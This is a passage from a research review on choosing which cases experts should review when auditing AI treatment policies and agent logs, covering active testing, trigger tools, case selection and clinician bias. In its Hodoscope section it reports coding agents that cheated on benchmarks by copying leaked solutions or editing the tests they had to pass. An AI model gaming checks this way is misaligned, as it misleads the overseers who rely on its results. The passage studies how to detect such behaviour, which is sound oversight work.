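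Recent work has applied these methods to language models, where running the model also takes a lot of compute. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) found that the surrogate can be smaller than the model under test and doesn't need updating during the review. They could also choose cases well without first running the tested model on them. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends active testing to tasks where the model writes free text, and reports results close to those of a Neyman allocation calculated in advance from the true error rates.

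*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) applies the same weighting to a learned policy for robots, drawing more tests from situations that a model rates as risky. The paper cautions that evaluators should use the actual weights and results to check whether precision improved, and that a pool of test situations may not match what the robot will meet in use. The same is true of hospital records, since even a perfect random sample of last year's admissions describes only that year.

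### Errors that the policy and the clinicians share

In 40 of the invented hospital's trajectories, the policy and the clinicians made the same mistake. Experts who review only disagreements will never find these errors, however large their budget is.

Experts who review only disagreements would also have no way of knowing how many errors the AI policy and existing practice share. If the error rate among the agreeing cases were 3% instead of 0.5%, there would be 240 shared errors, more than the 200 errors among the disagreements. A review of 100 disagreements would still find about ten errors.

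The policy and the clinicians are likely to share errors because the policy learns from the clinicians' records. If every doctor in a hospital starts a drug too late, the records contain no examples of starting it sooner, and a policy restricted to treatments seen in the records will be late too. Training that keeps a policy close to existing practice probably makes this worse, since it leaves fewer disagreements to review, even where the clinicians were wrong.

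A small sample of agreeing cases can reveal a common shared error, but it can't rule one out. Suppose the experts read 30 agreeing cases and find nothing wrong. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives 9.5%, so a rate of almost 10% is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% level of confidence. That would be 760 errors among the 8,000 agreeing cases. For any reasonably large sample with no errors, the upper limit is close to

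3 / n

where n is the number of cases reviewed. This is the *rule of three*, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If the experts find no errors in the sample, the estimated error rate is 0% and the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, as if they had proved that the policy never errs. Sawade and colleagues saw this happen regularly with small samples.

Experts must read many cases to prove that shared errors are rare. To bring the upper limit on the error rate down to 0.5%, they would need to read about 600 agreeing cases without finding an error. If the true rate is 0.5%, they have only a 5% chance of finding none. They must also be able to recognise the errors, which is harder when they make the same errors themselves.

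Shared errors don't matter, though, if a hospital only wants to know whether the policy is better than its doctors. *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*, by Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer, studies how to choose cases for comparing two models, such as a baseline and a challenger. When the two give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the case adds nothing to the difference between their error rates. Suppose that in the 2,000 disagreements the policy is wrong 10% of the time and the clinicians 6%. The policy's overall error rate is then 0.8 points higher than the clinicians' (20% of cases × 4 points), whatever the error rate among the agreeing cases. The hospital can therefore spend its whole budget on disagreements for this comparison, but it has to review agreeing cases as well to find out whether the policy is safe.

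### Searching for confident errors

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) defines an *unknown unknown* as a case in which a model is highly confident and wrong. In its example, a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats learns to go by colour, so it confidently labels a white dog as a cat. A reviewer who checked only the pictures the classifier was unsure about would never find the white dogs.

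The first approach was to ask people to look. According to *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020), early researchers paid people for each confident mistake they found and let them try out any example they thought might fool the model. Lakkaraju and colleagues automated the search:

1. Divide the confident cases into groups with similar features and similar confidence.
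2. Have an expert check one case from each group.
3. Choose the next group by adding its average payoff so far to a bonus that is larger for groups with few checks. An error pays 1, and every check has a cost.
4. Check a random case from the group with the highest total, and repeat until the budget runs out.

The bonus stops the search from settling too early on the first group where it finds an error. Because the search keeps returning to groups that contain errors, the raw error rate among the cases it selects will tend to overstate how common errors are overall.

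A reviewer could run the same search on the 8,000 agreeing cases, but it would take more than 30 reviews. If these cases were split into 40 equal groups and all 40 shared errors fell into the same group, a fifth of the cases in that group would contain an error. A first pass that reviewed one case from each group would take 40 reviews and have only a one-in-five chance of finding an error.

The search also assumes that errors cluster and that the recorded features can describe the clusters. In Oberst and Sontag's simulated hospital, where the researchers had removed glucose from the records, the patients with low glucose might have been scattered across many groups. Lakkaraju and colleagues accept that no search could do better than chance if the features carry no information about the errors.

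Maurer and Bennette (2018) raise a more basic objection in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*. A model that is 95% confident should be wrong 5% of the time, so someone who finds five errors in 100 such predictions has learned only that the model's confidence was accurate. Maurer and Bennette therefore search for places where errors are more common than the stated confidence implies. In a policy review, forty errors spread evenly over 8,000 agreeing cases may be the normal failure rate of medicine. Ten errors among 200 patients with the same rare illness, where the average rate predicts one, would suggest a specific, fixable fault.

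Independent rules can find errors that neither the policy nor the clinicians would notice. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) applies simple checks to a system that detects objects in video, such as flagging an object that flickers in and out of view. The checks caught errors even among the system's most confident detections, as well as mistakes in human labels. In a hospital, a rule might flag any drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy, whether the policy, the clinician or both had overlooked the allergy. But someone has to think of each rule, so the rules won't catch kinds of error that nobody has imagined.

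In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) ask how likely the next case is to show a kind of failure that testers haven't seen. The classic answer is the Good–Turing estimate, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of cases. If 100 random trajectories contain four failures, two of the same kind and two that each occur once, the estimated chance that the next trajectory shows a new kind is 2%.

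Testers usually check results as they go and stop when the results seem good enough, which invalidates an ordinary confidence limit. Li and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the chance of a new failure, and this limit stays valid however often testers check. On records of coding agents, it was also tighter than a standard Good–Turing limit that is valid for only one check. The basic method needs cases drawn at random from the situations in which people will use the system, but they also extend it to other sampling plans. Even when the chance of a new failure is low, the risk may be high, because a failure that occurs once in 1,000 cases may kill a patient.

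### Random cases or deviant ones?

Social scientists have argued about the same choice for years. A political scientist with data on 150 countries might have time to study only three of them closely, and she has to decide whether to pick the ones her statistical model explains worst or choose at random.

Seawright and Gerring (2008) argue in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* that random sampling usually isn't viable for very small numbers of cases. They describe seven ways of choosing cases deliberately. Several resemble the methods for reviewing policies: *deviant* cases have outcomes that the model failed to predict, *extreme* cases have unusual values, and *influential* cases strongly affect the model's results.

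The best argument for choosing cases deliberately is that a tiny random sample will probably miss the interesting ones. If the hypothetical hospital could review only five cases, a random sample would have an 11% chance of including an error, compared with 41% for a sample of five disagreements. A third of the time, the random sample would include no disagreements. Five random cases are also too few to give a useful estimate of the error rate, so the hospital would lose very little by choosing deliberately.

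Fearon and Laitin (2008) favour random selection, according to *Case Selection*, a chapter of the textbook Integrated Inferences. The best argument for it is that researchers who choose freely tend to choose cases that suit them. They already know which countries fit their theory, just as a critic of a medical policy knows which patient makes it look worst. Komorowski and colleagues made this complaint when they called Jeter and colleagues' patient "cherry-picked", a charge they could not have made if the patient had been drawn at random.

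In *A Careful Look at Modern Case Selection Methods*, Herron and Quinn (2016) used simulations to compare nine common methods of selecting cases for estimating the effect of a cause. Simple random sampling was among the methods that did well, which is good evidence that deliberate selection is not always better. But random sampling is well suited to estimating an effect, and someone who reads a chart to find out why a model failed has a different aim.

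Seawright's slides for IQMR (2025), a training institute for qualitative and mixed methods, separate these aims. They rate deviant cases as good for finding errors in how researchers measured the outcome, but only mixed for finding confounders. They rate cases with an extreme value of the cause as good for finding confounders and poor for finding errors in measuring the outcome. If the worry about a treatment policy is that the records leave out something the doctors knew, this would favour reviewing patients who received unusual doses over patients who died unexpectedly. But an unexpected death can also reveal a missing variable, as it did with Ji and colleagues' lung cancer patient.

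A hospital could also guard against cherry-picking without random selection by writing down its ranking formula and cut-off before anyone sees a chart, then reading the charts that rank above the cut-off. Critics could still dispute the formula, but they couldn't claim the hospital had hand-picked the patients. Ji and colleagues did not fully do this, since they chose their first state partly by eye.

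A fixed rule still gives no estimate for the whole pool, so the argument for random selection gets stronger as experts can review more charts. A hospital that can review only three would do better to pick charts where the AI policy and existing practice disagree. If it can review 100, it can use disagreement to decide how many charts to take from each group, then draw them at random within the group.

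## Does targeted selection find more problems than random sampling?

In the few direct tests so far, targeted selection found more problems than random sampling for the same amount of reading. The size of the advantage depended on how common the problems were and on what the researchers counted. Two tests used logs of language-model agents, and an older one used patient charts. No test of this kind seems to have been published for a treatment policy.

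### One hundred logs from each method

Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026), in *Signals*, compared three ways of choosing logs from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles airline and retail customer service while another language model plays the customer. They drew 100 logs at random, 100 in which the customer sent at least ten messages, and 100 using a score based on six signals:

- *Misalignment*: the customer rephrases or corrects something.
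- *Stagnation*: the agent repeats itself, or the conversation drags on.
- *Disengagement*: the customer gives up or asks for a human.
- *Satisfaction*: the customer says thanks or confirms that something worked.
- *Failure*: the agent uses a tool and gets nothing useful back.
- *Loop*: the agent keeps repeating the same tool call or cycle of calls.

Simple rules detect the signals, for example by matching phrases or comparing successive tool calls, so scoring a log takes almost no compute. The score excludes service outages and usage limits, which are outside the agent's control.

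Three annotators read all 300 logs in a shuffled order, without knowing which method had picked each one. They marked a log as informative if it gave a developer enough evidence to form at least one plausible idea for improving the agent. The majority decided:

| How the logs were chosen | All logs | Failed tasks | Successful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 76% (28 of 37) | 41% (26 of 63) |
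| At least ten customer messages | 74% | 84% (59 of 70) | 50% (15 of 30) |
| Signals | 82% | 96% (50 of 52) | 67% (32 of 48) |

The difference between signals and random selection is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but the signals' eight-point lead over selecting long conversations could easily be (p = 0.232; 95% interval about −3 to 19 points). The study would have needed about 400 logs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true eight-point difference. Selecting conversations by message count may therefore work nearly as well as using all six signals.

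Chen and colleagues calculate that finding one informative log took 1.22 reviews with signals and 1.85 with random selection. This treats every log as equally quick to read, but long conversations take longer, so selecting logs by message count probably gained less per hour of reading than per log. The same may be true of the signals, because a long conversation can itself count as stagnation.

### Did the signals only find failed tasks?

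Failed tasks were more often informative than successful ones, and they made up 70% of the long conversations but only 37% of the random logs. To remove this effect, Chen and colleagues recalculated each method's rate as if 37% of its logs were failures. For the signals, this gives

0.37 × 96.2% + 0.63 × 66.7% ≈ 77.6%

The adjusted rate for long conversations is 62.7%, which shrinks their lead over random selection from 20 points to about 9, so more than half of the original lead came from picking failures. The signals' lead over random selection shrinks only from 28 points to about 24. The gap between signals and long conversations widens to 15 points, but by a rough calculation its 95% interval still starts at about zero.

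A developer who already knows which tasks failed may not need the signals. In the random sample, 76% of the failed tasks were informative, compared with 82% of all the tasks the signals selected. Given the small numbers, reading failures at random would have worked about as well. But developers often don't know which tasks failed once real customers are using an agent. Signals can also find problems in tasks that succeeded, such as inefficient use of tools or a broken company rule.

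The benefit also varied by subject. In the airline tasks, 86% to 96% of logs were informative whichever method was used, which left little room for improvement. In the retail tasks, 78% of logs picked by signals were informative, compared with 66% of those picked because they were long and 35% of those picked at random.

The annotators often disagreed about which logs were informative. Their agreement was 0.477 on Gwet's AC1, a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Of the 210 logs that the majority called informative, 80 had only two of the three votes. When all three annotators found a log informative, they mostly agreed on the main reason (AC1 of 0.829).

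Random disagreement would tend to make the three methods look more alike, so it doesn't explain why the signals did better. A shared bias might explain some of it. The signals pick up visible trouble, such as a customer correcting the agent three times, and such trouble also makes it easy for an annotator to think of an improvement. Hiding the selection method from annotators doesn't remove this bias.

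### How soon does the first problem appear?

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) measured how many actions a reviewer has to read before reaching the first confirmed problem. Its method looks for actions that are more common in one group of logs than in others. The groups could be different models doing the same tasks, or one model doing two kinds of task. This is close to looking for departures from existing practice, with the other groups as the reference.

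The program works as follows:

1. A language model summarises each action, such as a command or an edit to a file, in two short lines that leave out the names of projects and files.
2. A second model converts the summaries into lists of numbers, and the program uses these to place similar actions close together on a two-dimensional map.
3. At each point p on the map, the program calculates how much denser the actions of group g are than those of the other groups on average:

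Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [1 / (K − 1)] × Σ f_h(p)

Here f_g(p) is the density of group g's actions at p, K is the number of groups, and the sum is over the other groups h. If the density is 0.30 in the group under review and averages 0.10 across the other two (0.05 and 0.15), the difference is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20.

4. The program then repeatedly picks the action with the highest score:

score = weight × distance to the nearest action already picked

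The weight rises with Δ, and the distance keeps the list from filling up with near-copies of one action. An action with weight 0.9 at distance 0.5 scores 0.45, slightly more than the 0.4 for an action with weight 0.2 at distance 2.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on logs from three coding benchmarks where agents had cheated, either by copying solutions that the benchmark had accidentally left available or by changing the tests they had to pass. They wrote strict automatic rules to identify clear cases of cheating, then ran each method ten times on random halves of the data. These are the average results:

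| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that were clear cheating | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| **Position of the first clear case** | | | |
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| No comparison with other groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| No density weighting (distance only) | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| **Clear cases among the first 20 actions** | | | |
| Full method | 5.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
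| Random order | 3.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The full method reached the first case of cheating between 6 and 23 times sooner than random order. These ratios depend heavily on how rare the cheating was. If 1.1% of actions are cheating, someone reading in random order needs about 90 actions on average to find one, so a better method can be much faster. On Commit0, they need only about six, so no method could have been more than about six times as fast.

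The advantage is smaller for a reviewer who continues after finding the first case. Over the first 20 actions, the full method found 1.7 times as many clear cases as random order on Commit0, about twice as many on SWE-bench, and six times as many on ImpossibleBench. The smaller advantage is partly deliberate, because the distance term moves the reviewer on to other kinds of behaviour after the first find.

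Choosing actions only for their variety did worse than random order, on average, on all three benchmarks. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because results varied so much between runs (standard deviations of 8, 107 and 30 positions). The cheating formed dense clusters, so a plausible reason for the loss is that spreading picks evenly over the map used many of them on isolated oddities.

A standard clustering method had a similar problem. It ranked actions by how poorly they fitted the other groups' clusters, and it could not tell a one-off oddity from something the group did repeatedly. On SWE-bench, it reached the first case at position 87, even though Zhong and colleagues had used the correct answers to choose its best setting. For a treatment policy, this suggests giving priority to an unusual recommendation made for hundreds of patients over one made once.

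Without the comparison with other groups, the method still found the first case at position 1 on Commit0 and position 4 on SWE-bench. It did much worse only on ImpossibleBench, where the position of the first case varied widely between runs. Over the first 20 actions, the comparison raised the number of clear cases from 3.7 to 5.6 on Commit0 and from 0.5 to 1.2 on ImpossibleBench, but made no difference on SWE-bench. The evidence that looking for departures from a reference adds anything to looking at what an agent does often therefore comes mainly from one benchmark, ImpossibleBench.

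### Finding a problem and recognising it

An automatic rule determined when the search in *Hodoscope* had reached a problem, so the positions are realistic only if a reviewer would recognise cheating on sight. Zhong and colleagues give a reason to doubt that. When they showed one of the SWE-bench actions to Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, it labelled the action "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after they had described this form of cheating. A person reading the action in isolation could make the same mistake.

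The researchers recognised the cheating themselves, in less than ten minutes and at most 12 actions for each benchmark. The cheating on ImpossibleBench and SWE-bench was already known, but the Commit0 flaw was a new discovery. After the maintainers fixed it, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each. This discovery is better evidence for the method than the average positions, because nobody was looking for the flaw and the drop in scores confirmed it.

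The positions also apply only to the group where the cheating was concentrated. A reviewer who didn't know which of the 15 Commit0 models to suspect might have had to check the top of every model's list.

Neither study measures how serious the problems were. In *Signals*, a log that shows a slightly inefficient search counts as much as one in which the agent cancels the wrong flight. *Signals* also doesn't count distinct problems. Its annotators sorted the informative logs into broad categories, and the mix was similar under every method, with 57% to 60% about the use of tools and most of the rest about the conversation. But the 49 logs about tools that were found using signals could all show the same fault, which would be much less useful to a developer than 49 different ones.

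Some problems are hard for these methods to find. Like any search for disagreements, *Hodoscope* can miss bad behavior that every group shares. It can also miss behavior that occurs in only a single run, however harmful, because one run may not form a visible cluster.

The rules in *Signals* also miss an agent that politely and efficiently gives the customer false information. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *TRACER* that agents often fail while writing fluently and confidently. Their risk score measures improbable wording, repetition, and replies or tool results that don't fit what came before, with a focus on the worst moments of a conversation. It predicted failed tasks better than earlier scores did, but that test did not involve choosing logs for people to read. Even a good predictor of failure could be an imperfect way to choose logs for review, since 9 of the 37 failed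 tasks in Chen and colleagues' random sample were uninformative and 26 of the 63 successful ones were informative.

In both comparisons, the researchers tested their own method against alternatives they had chosen. An independent team might find a smaller advantage, especially on logs from real customers.

### When random reading worked well

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that shop in simulated online marketplaces. The agents bought the best product for the user in 78.6% of episodes when the marketplace was neutral, but in only 17.3% when it promoted other products. To find out why, the researchers drew 200 of the 1,560 episodes in their main evaluation at random. One researcher read some of them without fixed categories, wrote a list of things to look for, and used it to code all 200. A second researcher checked the coding.

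The reading suggested three explanations, which they then tested in controlled experiments:

- **Agents stop searching too early.** Moving one inferior product into a sponsored position raised the number of agents that looked at it from 45 to 60 out of 60, and the number that bought it from 0 to 48.
- **Agents invent priorities.** When a request listed two equally important preferences, agents usually bought whichever of the products they had inspected was best on the preference listed first. Reversing the order reversed the choice (45 of 50 episodes one way and 41 of 50 the other).
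- **Agents decide before checking the facts.** When the search results left out part of the price, one model made 35 poor purchases in 60 episodes.

Li and colleagues say they base their conclusions on these experiments, not on how often each behaviour appeared in the 200 episodes. This avoids much of the difficulty of judging a method by what its reviewers noticed, because the experiments would probably have exposed a mistaken impression from the reading. The team also designed a procedure to counter the three weaknesses, and it raised one model's rate of best purchases from 11.7% to 66.7% on a subset of the tasks.

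Random reading was efficient here because failure was common. Agents missed the best product in about half of the episodes, so a random sample of 200 would contain roughly 100 failures. If only 1.1% of episodes had contained a problem, as was the case for actions on ImpossibleBench, the researchers could have expected to find about two in a sample of that size.

The random sample was also useful because it included successes. Agents often said that they had searched enough, in successful episodes as well as failed ones, so someone who read only the failures might have taken the statement as a warning sign. Many of the failures would also have been hard to find with signals, because an agent can buy an acceptable but inferior product without looping or annoying the customer. Li and colleagues did not try a targeted sample, so their study can't show whether one would have led to the same ideas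 with less reading.

### What hospitals have learned from triggers

Hospitals have used targeted chart review for decades. According to *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, early studies of diagnostic error relied on known cases, including malpractice claims, which tended to be more harmful. Researchers later turned to systematic ways of finding cases, including *triggers*, which are signs in a patient's record that an error or injury is more likely to have occurred, such as an unplanned return to hospital.

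The most direct comparison used 212,165 primary care visits in two American health systems. Physicians who did not know how each chart had been selected found diagnostic errors in

- 20.9% of the visits they reviewed that had led to an unplanned hospital stay within 14 days,
- 5.4% of those with an unscheduled return visit within 14 days,
- 2.1% of control visits with neither trigger.

In *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors*, the sample at one of the two sites contained 886 records selected by triggers and 414 controls. Reviewers found about ten times as many errors per chart in records selected by the hospital-stay trigger as in the controls, and less than three times as many in those selected by the return-visit trigger. Hindsight may have increased the difference, since a reviewer who can see that a patient soon ended up in hospital may be more likely to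 call the earlier diagnosis a mistake.

Most of the errors could still have been in visits without a trigger. If 200,000 visits had neither trigger, an error rate of 2.1% would mean 4,200 errors among them. The 95% interval for the rate is 0.1% to 3.3%, which would mean 200 to 6,600 errors.

A low-yield trigger can also cover more errors than a high-yield one. HealthDay's *Rules-Based Electronic Triggers Effectively ID Missed Opportunities in Diagnosis* reports on a study of emergency departments for American veterans. Reviewers read a random sample of the visits that each trigger had flagged and looked for missed opportunities to make the right diagnosis. Multiplying each yield by the number of flagged visits gives a rough total:

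| Trigger | Visits flagged | Yield | Missed opportunities implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal test result without follow-up | 2,090 | 52.4% | 1,100 |
| High risk of stroke | 203 | 47.0% | 95 |
| Unexpected return to hospital | 14,879 | 23.0% | 3,400 |
| Unexpected return to the emergency department | 116,785 | 11.0% | 12,800 |

A hospital that reviewed only the cases flagged by the trigger with the best yield would miss most of these. Similarly, reviewers who looked only at a treatment policy's most extreme recommendations could miss smaller mistakes that affected far more patients.

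A second filter can raise the yield further, but it can also discard real errors. *Machine Learning to Enhance Electronic Detection of Diagnostic Errors* applied a machine-learned filter to charts that triggers had already flagged. The yield rose from 48% to 92% for patients with dizziness and from 30% to 93% for patients with abdominal pain, but the filter discarded 5 of the 31 real errors in the abdominal pain group. The study was also small, with only 82 dizziness charts and 104 abdominal pain charts.

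A yield based only on the cases left after screening also leaves out the time spent on the excluded ones. In *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers*, a physician screened the flagged charts by hand to decide which to exclude from further review.

Most trigger studies can't show how much better triggers are than random sampling. Griffey, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Trial of the Emergency Department Trigger Tool for Adverse Event Detection*, found adverse events (harm to patients) in 44.3% of 8,996 reviewed visits. They chose the visits according to how many triggers each had, so the figure is a poor guide to what a random sample would have found. Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson (2025), in *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients*, reviewed 100 studies and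 found that 66 did not report any predictive value.

On average, the most widely used set of triggers, the Global Trigger Tool, flagged 86.6% of patients who had an adverse event and 31.8% of those who did not. If 200 of a hospital's 1,000 patients had an adverse event, the tool would flag about 173 of them, along with 254 other patients. About 41% of the flagged charts would then involve an adverse event, twice the 20% expected from a random sample, but the tool would miss 27 of the 200 patients.

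An older set of criteria, from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, flagged 84.5% of patients who had an adverse event but correctly left only 11.5% of the other patients unflagged. In the same hospital, its yield would be 19%, no better than random selection. The 11.5% figure comes from a single study, so this is weak evidence against the Harvard criteria, but it illustrates how a tool can find most adverse events without saving reviewers any time.

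*Monitoring Diagnostic Safety Risks in Emergency Departments* describes a planned study that would compare charts with a trigger to charts without one, matched on patients' demographics and their other illnesses or severity. This should show whether a trigger adds anything to what the patient's condition already suggests. It would not measure the gain over reading charts at random, because the matched charts are not typical of all visits.

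Choosing charts by outcome can leave out whole departments. *The Harvard medical practice study trigger system performance in deceased patients* notes that departments where few patients die, such as dermatology, would rarely learn about their own adverse events from a review of deaths. If experts reviewing a treatment policy started with patients who died, their review would have the same gap.

### The missing test on treatment policies

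None of this shows how well targeted selection works for treatment policies. Ji and colleagues read only charts selected by their rules. Tan and colleagues used disagreement to compare ways of defining the reward, not to choose charts for review.

The results for agents may not apply to drug dosing. An agent that changes its own tests has clearly cheated, and a reviewer who knows what to look for can confirm it from the log, but it is much harder to judge from a chart whether a rare drug dose was appropriate.

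A hospital could adapt the design of *Signals* by giving clinicians a shuffled set of charts, some drawn at random and some chosen for disagreement with the policy. At the error rates from the previous section's invented hospital (10% of disagreements and 2.4% of random cases), it would need about 150 charts from each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reading all 300 would take roughly 150 hours at 30 minutes per chart. Clinicians would probably guess where many of the charts came from, because the policy's recommendations would look much stranger in the charts chosen for disagreement. They should also record how serious each error is and whether they have already seen the same fault in another chart, so that a method doesn't look better just because it repeatedly finds one minor problem.

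## When the expert and the policy differ, how can a reviewer tell which is right?

A policy can improve on existing practice only by departing from it, so a departure doesn't show that the policy is wrong. A good average score doesn't show that it is right about a particular patient either, so someone still has to decide who was right in each case. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues estimated that their sepsis model chose better treatments than doctors did across 6,928 patients. Among patients with abnormal readings in many organ systems, they estimated that the doctors chose better, though with wide uncertainty.

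### Four possible verdicts

A reviewer who compares the recorded treatment with the policy's can reach four main conclusions:

- *The policy is wrong.* A patient with infected, leaking heart valves already has high blood pressure, and the policy recommends a much larger dose of vasopressor.
- *The policy lacked information that the practitioner had.* A patient's blood pressure is low, so the policy recommends fluids. The doctor has just seen on an ultrasound scan that the heart is overfilled, and gives none.
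- *Both choices are defensible.* One clinician in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* would have tried fluids first but was willing to follow a recommendation for a vasopressor, calling the decision "a coin toss anyway".
- *Practice was wrong.* A doctor gives a fourth litre of fluid to a patient whose lungs are filling up and whose blood pressure didn't respond to the first three. The policy would have switched to a vasopressor.

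A wrong policy and missing information can look the same in a chart, because following the advice would harm the patient in both cases. The reviewer can tell them apart by asking whether the advice would make sense if the policy's variables were all anyone knew about the patient. If it wouldn't, the policy is wrong. If it would, the developers should add the missing information or leave such patients to their doctors.

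### How far do clinicians agree with each other?

In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthesiologists reviewed 48 reports of accidents during anaesthesia. They agreed more often than chance would predict (p < 0.0001) on whether the care was appropriate. With so many reviewers and reports, even weak agreement could produce a p-value that small, so the result doesn't show that one reviewer's opinion is enough.

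Clinicians differ widely in the treatments they choose for the same patient. Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 American critical care physicians four to six complex sepsis cases each, with 14 to 16 possible treatments per case. Between them, physicians who saw no AI advice chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case. A panel of five specialists had already rated every option from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help), without seeing the model's output. The unaided physicians chose an option with the panel's top rating 47.1% of the time.

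That figure probably makes the physicians look worse than they were. The panel rated at least three options per patient as somewhat likely to help, and sometimes only one of them had the top score, so many of the "misses" may have been reasonable. The researchers had also picked difficult cases, and the median decision took 106 seconds, far less than a proper chart review takes.

Physicians' doses vary too. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues studied 19 physicians prescribing for simulated sepsis patients. Their fluid doses differed from the group's average for the same patient by an average of 217 mL per hour. Over four hours, that is nearly 870 mL, slightly more than the dose the AI Clinician recommended for the heart surgery patient.

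One expert's preference for the doctor's choice is therefore weak evidence against the policy, even if the policy is worse than doctors on average. In Sivaraman and colleagues' study, the model's recommendation was a top-rated choice 31.8% of the time, compared with 47.1% for the physicians' decisions. If the model's successes were independent of the physicians', only the physician would make a top-rated choice in about 32% of decisions (0.471 × 0.682), and only the model in about 17% (0.318 × 0.529). The model would therefore make the top-rated choice in about a third of the decisions where exactly one of them did. The true share is probably lower, because some cases are easier for both.

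The treating doctor can also be the one who disagrees with other experts. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* describes a study in which 24 intensive-care clinicians saw four real cases, chosen because the AI Clinician's advice differed from common practice. One patient was a 63-year-old woman with low blood pressure, whose doctor had increased the vasopressor and left the fluids unchanged. The policy recommended more fluid and no change in the vasopressor, and most of the senior physicians who had not seen its advice chose the same. Only about six clinicians saw each case without advice, so this is a majority of a very small group.

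### How knowing the outcome changes the verdict

Reviewers tend to judge a decision by how it turned out (*outcome bias*) and to think afterwards that the result was easier to foresee than it was (*hindsight bias*).

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested whether the permanence of an injury affects how reviewers judge the care. They gave 112 practising anaesthesiologists 21 cases in which anaesthesia had injured a patient. They wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and divided the versions between reviewers at random. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate by about 30 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by nearly as much.

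Later experiments found the same bias. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners scored diagnostic decisions in six short cases, each ending in either a good or a bad outcome. The average score was 6.26 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one, on a scale where 5 or below is inadequate. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, 191 participants, mostly emergency physicians, gave lower ratings after a bad outcome in three of four cases, but not in the case where the researchers had defined the care as excellent. Perhaps outcomes sway people most when the quality of care is debatable, as it usually is when a policy and a doctor disagree.

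Knowing the outcome is a particular problem when the selection method looks for patients who died but, according to a model, would have survived under the policy. Every chart then shows a death after the doctor's treatment, while nobody has seen how the policy's treatment would have turned out. Reviewers who know the outcome will tend to favour the policy. If all the charts came from survivors, the bias would favour the doctors.

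### What happens when clinicians see the policy's advice?

The AI's recommendation can also influence the reviewer. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluids and vasopressors for patients from the AI Clinician's data. Doctors who saw the AI Clinician's suggestion prescribed fluid doses that differed by an average of 90 mL per hour from those of doctors who saw only the patient's data. For doctors who saw what their peers had prescribed, the difference was 70 mL per hour and not statistically significant. Both figures include some ordinary variation, because the measure counts differences in either direction. Adding an explanation to the AI's suggestion made no clear difference.

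Clinicians are fairly good at rejecting extreme advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 physicians in a simulated ward. Each physician saw six patients and six recommendations written by the researchers, four safe and two unsafe. Physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting those where they asked for a second opinion.

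They would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If one in ten recommendations were unsafe, only about 24% of those they stopped would be unsafe. The unsafe doses were extreme, so smaller mistakes may be harder to catch. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

Eye tracking gives some idea of how physicians spotted the unsafe doses. The 19 physicians in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, which draws on the same experiment, looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (962 fixations compared with 704). Almost all of the increase was on the recommendation and little was on the explanations, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference there. They didn't look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more often. Perhaps they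 mostly noticed that the dose was far from what they expected. If so, the same reaction would make them reject an unusual dose that was better than theirs.

Advice can still help a doctor who is treating a patient. Sivaraman and colleagues found that physicians who saw the model's single recommended treatment made a top-rated choice 56.3% of the time, though the improvement over unaided physicians was not statistically significant. Many of those who saw poor advice chose a neighbouring option that was better. But physicians who saw the recommendation chose that exact treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. This influence is a problem if the physicians are supposed to be testing the model.

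### How to design the reading

The best-supported precaution is to withhold the outcome at first. Reviewers should see the record only up to the moment of the decision and give a verdict before they read the rest. If they change their minds after reading the later notes, they should record a second verdict and keep the first.

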